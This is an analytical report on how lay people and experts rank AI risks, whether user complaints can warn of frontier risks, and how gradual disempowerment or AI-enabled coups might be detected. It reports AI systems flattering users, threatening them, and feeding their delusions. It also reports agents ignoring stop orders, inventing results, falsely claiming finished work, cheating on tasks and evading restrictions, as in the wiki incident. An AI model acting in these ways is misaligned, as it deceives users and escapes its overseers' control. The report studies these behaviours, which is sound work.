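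People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This *availability heuristic* makes unprecedented events seem less likely, so the public may not fear an AI catastrophe above all else, even though it seems to have every quality on both of Slovic's lists. Trippenbach and colleagues use the heuristic to explain why news in 2025 of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot drew much more public interest than years of warnings about extinction. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* cites a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues that fits this pattern. Its participants thought most chatbot risks unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation, which they had presumably encountered.

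People are also poor at adjusting their concern to the size of a harm, which is known as *scope neglect*. The economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people judge human deaths in a similar way, a ranking by lay people might barely distinguish a disaster that kills a million people from one that kills everybody.

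### Ranking harms

Trippenbach and colleagues tested how AI risks compare when people have to choose between them. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people in the United States 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The researchers used these choices to calculate the relative strength of every message. Respondents could not call everything important, as they can when a pollster asks whether AI should be "a global priority".

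Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured what would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition, rather than which risk they thought most likely or most serious. Answers to these questions can differ a great deal. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about loss of control, and their own earlier survey in five countries found 57% concerned about jobs, so concern about the two risks is about equal. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues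 (2025) stress that what people think, feel and do are separate things, and that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction did so badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine any of them. Respondents may instead have thought extinction unlikely, or doubted that a petition would prevent it. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", was enough to pull down the score for mental health.

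### How the experts compare

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 AI experts ranked the risks very differently. They rated them over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds (a Delphi study). They judged the most severe risks to be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. On average, they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if the world carried on as usual.

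The experts' numbers also have problems. The paper describes them as summaries of what the experts believed, not as calibrated frequencies. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 89%. But they overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, and the panel gave no overall figure that would show how much. The severity scale also builds in a form of scope neglect, because its top category covers everything from an epidemic that kills a million people to human extinction.

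The choice of experts may also have affected the results, because people who consider AI risk overblown may be less willing to answer three rounds of questions about it. The forecasting tournament may have had a similar problem, since 42% of its experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

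O'Donovan and colleagues sought a wider range of views by inviting people who had posted AI papers online, although only 7.6% responded. From a list of possible harms, the respondents chose the same top three as the British public had in a 2023 survey: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The Delphi panel was also worried about false information.

AI researchers and the public disagree much more about benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive about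 AI, compared with 4% of the public.

### Competence or values?

Better information should bring lay people and experts together if they differ only in competence, but if they differ in values, they could agree on every fact and still rank the risks differently. The evidence suggests that their estimates differ because of competence. Lay forecasts were much less accurate on questions with known answers, and a difference in values can't explain the gap between estimates of 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million.

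Yet the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so competence cannot explain their disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly moved either side. Different values should not explain much either, because whether AI will cause extinction is a factual question. The two sides apparently disagree about how to reason when data are lacking.

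Rankings leave more room for values than forecasts do. A person who puts job losses above extinction may think extinction very unlikely, may care more about people alive today than about future generations, or may want to act where action seems useful. A forecaster could correct only the first of these. Slovic defended lay judgements similarly, arguing that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns, such as fairness and consent, that a count of deaths leaves out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that many of the public's departures from expert opinion are plain mistakes, of the kind that the availability heuristic produces. Both can be right about different people. A survey could distinguish mistakes from differences in values by asking each person to give a risk a probability, a severity and a priority, then checking whether the priority changed when the person learned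 more about its probability and severity.

Self-interest may be a third factor in the disagreement about benefits. AI researchers know more than the public about what the technology can do, but their careers also depend on it. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

Lay people who deferred to experts would still have to judge which experts to trust. AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between study participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so comparing the forecasters' track records would not settle the choice.

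## Can users' reports about chatbots and agents warn of frontier risks?

People who are bad at estimating the chance of a catastrophe may still notice when a chatbot lies to them. Poor forecasts by laypeople are therefore not a reason to avoid collecting users' reports, though those reports have other weaknesses.

Most complaints about AI have no bearing on catastrophe. A chatbot that gets a train time wrong is a nuisance, and a billion wrong train times would be a very large nuisance. A user's complaint can warn of something worse if it meets three conditions:

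1. The small harm has the same cause as the feared catastrophe.
2. That cause grows, or at least persists, as models become more capable.
3. The user can see the harm.

The space shuttle's seals show how such a test works. After a cold launch a year before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers examined the recovered boosters and found soot where hot gas had leaked past a seal. The leak had the same cause as the later disaster, and colder weather would make it worse. The astronauts on that flight could not have reported the soot.

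### Three chatbots

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were posting screenshots of it insulting and threatening them. The blackmail threat that Bengio and colleagues cite dates from this period. On 16 February, *The New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft had missed an earlier warning. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that a user of a test version had complained about the chatbot's misbehavior on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022. Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model and that it tended to copy the tone of the messages it received. On 17 February, the company limited conversations to five turns.

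Users could see this harm. But if Microsoft's explanation was right, the cause was a kind of confusion that should disappear as models improve, so the case fails the second condition. The cause could also be described as a company releasing a system before it understood how the system behaved. That could lead to a catastrophe too, and more capable models won't fix it. Both descriptions are true, which is a weakness of the test, because any fault counts as a precursor if its cause is described broadly enough. The broad description is still useful here because it identifies a specific problem Microsoft could fix, which is that a complaint on its forum did not stop the launch.

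The second case is a better precursor. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update liked it.

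VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, and even support for delusions, after the new version's release. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, including users' feedback, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, said it would block releases over behavioural problems, and planned a trial stage for users who volunteer to give feedback.

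Users had also helped to cause the problem. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the flattery, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a written complaint, but a rating records only whether they liked it. A company that collects millions of ratings may therefore still have very little of the information it needs.

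The model flattered users because training rewarded it for winning approval, which is not the same as serving people well. Many researchers who worry about loss of control fear the same mechanism in stronger systems, which might learn to hide a mistake because hiding it earns more approval than admitting it. This cause plausibly grows stronger with capability, because a more capable model is better at working out what will please people. The third condition held only because the flattery was so crude. The users in the trial had not objected to it, and subtler flattery might never have drawn a complaint.

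In the third case, other people often notice the harm before the person harmed does. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases at the time. By the middle of 2025, relatives and journalists were describing many. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own records that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been about 560,000 people. It worked with clinicians to change how its models respond to such users.

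This problem and the flattery have overlapping causes, since the model agrees with whatever the user believes. The problem could grow if more capable models are also more persuasive, and a persuasive system could talk people into helping it avoid a shutdown. But someone who thinks a chatbot has revealed a great truth to them does not complain, and may well give it a thumbs-up. A whole society's growing dependence on AI is a slower process, which no single complaint would reveal.

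One of OpenAI's automated methods has the same blind spot. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. The method should find users upset by a chatbot, but it would miss a deluded user who is delighted with the chatbot. A relative might notice the delusion, so a reporting channel should be open to people who have never had an account.

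### Complaints about agents

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files or sending email, so its failures can leave evidence that a user is likely to notice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched public posts on X, formerly Twitter, for such evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert without involving conflicting goals, or the reverse.

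The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model filtered out the clearly irrelevant ones. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how convincingly they showed a real case, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible. The researchers then merged posts about the same event.

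| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In these incidents, agents ignored orders to stop, worked around restrictions on what they could change, invented results, and claimed to have finished work they had not done. In the only incident to score 8, an agent submitted code to a widely used software project and, when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him. No incident scored 9, and 516 of the 698 scored 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic. Most of the damage was minor or reversible, though some users permanently lost files.

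These complaints satisfy the third condition, but whether they satisfy the other two depends on why the agents misbehaved. If an agent deleted files because it misunderstood its instructions, better models should do so less often. If it understood them but still finished the task its own way, a better model might do more damage. A screenshot rarely shows which happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that simple incompetence may better explain the more severe harms they found.

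The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More people talking about scheming therefore does not fully explain the increase. But several companies released new agents during those months, and people may have been using agents more. Determining whether agents schemed more often or were just used more would require knowing how many tasks they carried out, which only the companies know. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes calculating the rate directly from records of real use, by having a model flag suspicious cases and dividing their number by the total.

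### Finding 100 reports in a million

The study checked for errors on only 52 posts, each scored by two experts. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. A joint score contains less random error than one person's score and is therefore easier to match, so the higher figure does not show that Claude was better than a human expert. The researchers had also picked Claude as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates its result.

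The bigger difficulty is that true precursors are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 reports, of which 100 describe true precursors. Its filter catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The filter would then flag 90 true precursors and 9,999 other reports. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged reports would describe a true precursor, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all reports correctly.

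| Filter | True precursors flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two independent filters of the first kind | 81 | 100 | 45% |

This is a reason to pay for a second review of the flagged reports rather than to ignore users. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 1,700 hours, which is roughly a year's work and a trivial cost for a large AI company. A second automated filter would also help a great deal, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The same misleading screenshot may cause two language models to make the same mistake.

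The same arithmetic applies to the posts on X. If Claude had wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the 183,420 posts it scored, that would have produced about 917 false alarms, more than the 895 posts it accepted in total. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low, because even 52 correct rejections would rule out only rates above about 6%. The researchers read many of the striking cases themselves, so it is safe to conclude that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but the figure of 698 is much less secure.

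Widespread faults are easier to find than a rare event that one person sees once. Thousands of people described the same chatbot flattery in the same week, and nobody needed a filter to notice their reports.

### What nobody complains about

Complaints can fall while a problem gets worse if users notice less of it. Suppose one model deceives its users 1,000 times and they notice half of the deceptions, while its successor deceives them 3,000 times and they notice a tenth. If users complain about every deception they notice, the company receives 500 complaints about the first model and 300 about the second, a 40% drop even though deception has tripled.

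This is one reason to compare users' reports with evidence from inside companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR did not search for users' complaints, so the list can't show how many of these cases users would have found. But in five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so a developer who read the logs could have caught all 44.

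Users also can't report problems in models that a company is still training or testing, because they don't have access to them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote itself notes for later use, including instructions to ignore messages from its developers.

Outsiders sometimes see such models anyway. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating began to post on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the agents created backups in response. In late August, two researchers searching the internet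 for unauthorised activity by AI agents recognised the edits as an example. OpenAI officials had by then known about the incident for some time, according to people familiar with the matter. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story on 4 September.

The wiki incident meets the first two conditions better than most complaints. The agents got around restrictions to complete a task, which is what people fear from a loss of control, and more capable agents could do it more effectively. The moderator was neither a user nor an expert on AI, and saw the evidence more than two months before the researchers did. But someone who finds thousands of strange edits on a website has little reason to suspect an AI company's test, and deleting them is the sensible response.

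Outsiders did well at measuring the extent of the problem after somebody had identified it. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six independent investigators or groups, who matched usernames and scraps of text from the wiki with posts elsewhere. Their counts differed, but those the reporters interviewed agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites, including a high-school chemistry wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) is more cautious about the volunteers' finds, most of which consisted of a handful of posts that nobody had independently confirmed or traced to a company.

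Incident databases should make this kind of matching easier, but they can get events badly wrong, as the wiki case shows. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the episode with a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. A count of entries by year would include incidents in 2023 and 2024 that never happened, and might miss the real one.

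Databases that depend on the news also reflect journalists' preference for what is new, emotional or deadly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, included only a small fraction of their cases. Their own source, posts on X, has a different bias. People who post about AI there are disproportionately technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented and chatbots in schools and clinics under-represented. Employees who see something alarming at work often can't post it because the transcript is confidential.

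### Where a user can report

Ordinary people in the EU can complain to the authorities about breaches of the law, but not about strange AI behaviour as such. Someone whose agent ignored an order to stop may have seen a precursor to a frontier risk without seeing anything illegal. According to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, individuals and organisations can use the main complaint tool to report alleged infringements. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* asks for the country where the incident occurred, a detailed description of the infringement, and the complainant's name and contact details. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* allows anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to an AI provider.

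California's law on frontier models, SB 53, comes closer to a public warning system. The passage reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for "a member of the public" to report a "critical safety incident". The form must ask for the date, a short description, and why the incident qualifies. Few incidents that a user might see would qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. All three require that harm has already occurred, so reports of them would come too late to serve as early warnings.

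The law's fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This category describes a precursor, but the deception is aimed at the developer, so a user would rarely see it.

Companies' reporting duties are stronger than the public's rights. California gives companies 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt (McGuireWoods, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish only anonymous yearly totals. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two. But the EU's Code of Practice sets its deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of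 agents fits neither category cleanly, according to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

OpenAI published its own voluntary framework on 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, and that the company aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists end-user feedback as one way to flag a safety incident at the company, but OpenAI makes no comparable promise to investigate when a customer presses the thumbs-down button.

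Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite as a precedent, lets patients report suspected side effects directly to the medicines regulator. They don't have to prove that the drug caused the effect or that anyone broke the law. The regulator looks for patterns across many reports, any one of which may be wrong. Under an equivalent scheme for AI, users could report that an agent kept going after being told to stop, and specialists with access to the company's logs would investigate why.

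## Can participation reveal concentration of power and gradual loss of human influence?

Users can report an event, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop, but some structural risks may produce no such event. People could lose their influence over a government through thousands of sensible decisions, or a small group could prepare in secret to take power. In both cases, every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked centralisation of power among the most severe risks.

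Both dangers arise because rulers and companies have always needed many other people to cooperate with them, and AI could end that need.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott. They also do it implicitly, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. It could disappear in five steps:

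1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at a growing share of work, including making decisions.
2. Competition pushes organisations to use them. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments feel similar pressure from rival states.
3. Workers lose income and bargaining power. Pay for labour has been about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Without wages, most people would have much less say in what the economy produces.
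4. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. States that live on oil revenue already show some of this effect.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

A remedy for one loss of influence can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a basic income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

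People can lose influence without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic means of regaining their influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. He points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of losing influence to AI could similarly provoke a backlash before most of the loss occurs.

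Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that people might not notice the change and coordinate in time, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Their co-author David Duvenaud puts the odds of things going well at about one in five, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). Early reports from the public could change the outcome if Jedlička is right, but if Duvenaud is right, people might describe their situation accurately and still be unable to change it.

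### A small group that stops needing help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster and more deliberate route. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Once AI systems can do this work, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company could replace the people who might refuse, and act before anyone else could organise.

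The replacements could be openly loyal, for instance if a president automated the army with systems that obeyed only the president. A developer could also build a secret loyalty into systems that other organisations then buy and trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI systems much better at strategy or hacking than anything their opponents have.

Gradual disempowerment could happen over decades without anyone planning it, whereas a seizure of power requires plotters who hide their intentions and could take only days. Gradual disempowerment could also make a seizure of power easier. For example, a government that had automated its police only to save money would have removed the officers who could refuse an illegal order.

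### Who has named these dangers?

At least one member of the public described something close to gradual disempowerment before Kulveit and colleagues published their account. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a roundtable where six people, recruited through a June 2023 survey, spoke to OpenAI. One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which has stopped people memorising routes. She worried that people would lose the ability to think independently, and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap."

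Another participant expected AI to become better than people at every decision. Governments and others would then rely on it, which "will make us lose control over our life". The participant added, "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot."

This second remark shares three elements with the account that Kulveit and colleagues gave about a year and a half later. In both, AI surpasses people at making decisions, institutions come to rely on it, and people lose control even if the decisions are good. The participant did not explain why institutions would be unable to stop relying on AI, or why people could not take control back. Kulveit and colleagues explained this by competition and by institutions no longer depending on people.

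The resemblance doesn't show that one account led to the other. Kulveit and colleagues trace related ideas to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and quote a description of "a gradual handing-over of control" that the AI researchers Critch and Russell published in the same month as the survey. So the participant named a danger that some experts already knew about. The six were volunteers whom the organisers had interviewed to check that they were seriously interested, so their remarks show that lay people can name this risk, but not how many would.

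Political leaders have also taken up the subject. The Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Six of its 33 principles come under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power". Its signatories oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies, and want the benefits of AI shared broadly. They also want decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life to have democratic support, not to be imposed by companies or governments. A principle on "societal lock-in" rules out AI development that would irreversibly limit people's control over their future.

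The Declaration therefore addresses gradual disempowerment fairly directly, but it addresses a seizure of power less fully. One principle requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", which would apply to an AI system with a secret loyalty, but no principle covers AI systems that replace soldiers or police.

Ordinary citizens did not write it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that it came out of several workshops and that a coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it. A news report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes that meeting as a secret gathering of about 90 political, community and thought leaders, who did not know who else was invited until they arrived.

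The group was politically diverse, and its supporters range from Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor. But the organisers chose people for their prominence, so they are not a random sample of any population. A later petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, seeks a million signatures from the public. Its signatories will be self-selected, so even a million of them would not be a random sample.

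The Declaration is also weak evidence that non-experts discovered the danger independently, because David Krueger and Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, endorsed it. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 69% of 1,004 likely US voters preferred preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly, while 16% preferred the view that concentration is natural and policy should not punish size. Voters evidently like the principle when a pollster offers it, but they might not have raised it themselves, and some may have cared only about sharing the benefits.

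### What people could notice as it happens

The best argument for using participation to detect gradual disempowerment is that people experience most of it directly. For example, an employee who once got a raise by threatening to leave finds that the threat no longer works. Software stops a man's disability payments, and when he appeals, the same software rejects the appeal.

Developers would not find these harms by testing a model, because the model may be working perfectly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use, through job losses, to people being unable to afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen in society, after release. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, wants workers to help decide when and how AI is developed and deployed.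 Workers would be among the first to see the effects.

Some people also come to regret relying on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. About 270 of them (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it because the messages did not sound like them.

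The true rate is probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. But these cases fall far short of a loss of influence over governments and markets. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected, because if people who defer to AI outcompete people who don't, more and more important work may stop reflecting what anyone values. Their data do not test this hypothesis.

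### Why people might miss it

Each person sees only a small part of the change. An employee who can't get a raise may blame a stingy manager or a weak economy, and may be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that every decision to hand work to AI could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens people's ability to challenge decisions.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how isolation can hide even a severe harm. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon software had created. When managers phoned for help, staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The managers had experienced the harm themselves, but they couldn't see the pattern until they found one another.

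Slow change also alters what people consider normal. If workers lost 3% of their bargaining power each year, few would notice the loss in any single year, but after 20 years they would have only about 54% of it left. Someone who took their first job in the tenth year would have no experience of the stronger position workers once held. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces, too, might not detect small losses of human control until they had already given up authority. It suggests studies that follow the same systems over time.

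A harder problem is that AI may benefit workers before it harms them. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A plausible reason is that the tasks only people can do become more valuable as other tasks get cheaper, until too few of them are left to keep wages up. If the model is right, workers asked while wages were rising would truthfully say that AI had made them better off.

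Something similar already happens with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

### What insiders can see

None of this helps much against a secret plan to seize power. Members of the public might notice that the government had bought autonomous weapons or dismissed an inspector, but either could have an innocent explanation.

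Employees of an AI company are much better placed to notice concentration of power. They could discover that a model's training rewarded loyalty to one executive, or that somebody had switched off the logs for a particular user. An army officer might learn that a single office controlled new systems. Insiders also often know about lesser problems first. For example, OpenAI officials knew before the public that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki.

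AI weakens whistleblowing against this risk in particular, because it reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the chance is about 5%. Conspirators would also choose the five people least likely to talk, which would lower the chance further.

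This is a reason to set up protected channels before companies and governments automate their most sensitive work, and to open them to people such as soldiers and civil servants who only use an AI company's system, since they may lack the professional connection that the European Commission's whistleblower tool requires. Outside auditors with access to the training records could also look for a secret loyalty without relying on somebody's conscience.

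### From scattered reports to an indicator

Detecting a gradual loss of human influence requires turning many partial observations into a measure that people can follow over time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Companies and public records could supply most of that information. Kulveit and colleagues also want to know whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and the public's experience is more useful for judging that.

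Take the appeals that no human hears. Advice centres and unions collect complaints about them, which can show that the problem exists and what to ask about. A statistics office could then survey a random sample of people about whom an automated system had made an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a benefit. The indicator would be the share of those who wanted to challenge the decision who reached a person able to change it. The results might look like this:

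| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to challenge the decision | 500 | 500 |
| Tried to challenge it | 400 | 200 |
| Reached a person able to change it | 300 | 100 |
| Tried and failed | 100 | 100 |
| **Indicator** | **60%** | **20%** |

If everyone who tried and failed complained, there would be 100 complaints in both years, and an official counting them would see no change. But the indicator falls by two-thirds because many people have stopped trying. With 500 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so chance would not explain the fall. The survey also works when expectations shift, because people report what happened to them rather than whether things have got worse.

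The people who handle appeals know whether a human reviewed a case and had any real authority, which respondents may not know. If appeal handlers report that they almost never reverse a decision, the statistics office should not count them as able to change one.

A fall in the indicator at one agency might only reflect a budget cut. It would be more worrying if the indicator fell at banks, employers and benefit offices at once, and fell most where AI had replaced the most staff. But nobody knows what level would be dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open research questions. It may be more informative to see whether the indicator recovers after a legislature orders agencies to restore human review. If it does, people have lost some influence but can still get it back.

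AI could help collect the reports, but it might distort them. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, lets citizens explain a problem to a chatbot, which asks further questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. This guards against misquotation, but the summary may still leave out things the chatbot never asked about.

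The foundation also reports a poll of 57 participants at a workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul in July 2026. They agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives. An indicator of lost influence could fail for the same reason, since a government that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to publish the figures or act on them. Collection should start, and the law should set out what must happen if the figures fall, while officials still need people's votes, taxes and labour.

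## How far do information hazards and secrecy limit open participation?

A statistics office can publish figures on failed appeals without helping anyone commit a crime. Publishing evidence of weapons uplift is riskier, because the details of what a model can teach may also teach the reader. Bostrom (2011) named this general problem in *Information Hazards* and sorted it into more than 30 types. He did not try to determine how common or serious they are, so identifying a hazard is not enough by itself to justify secrecy.

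### Data, ideas and attention

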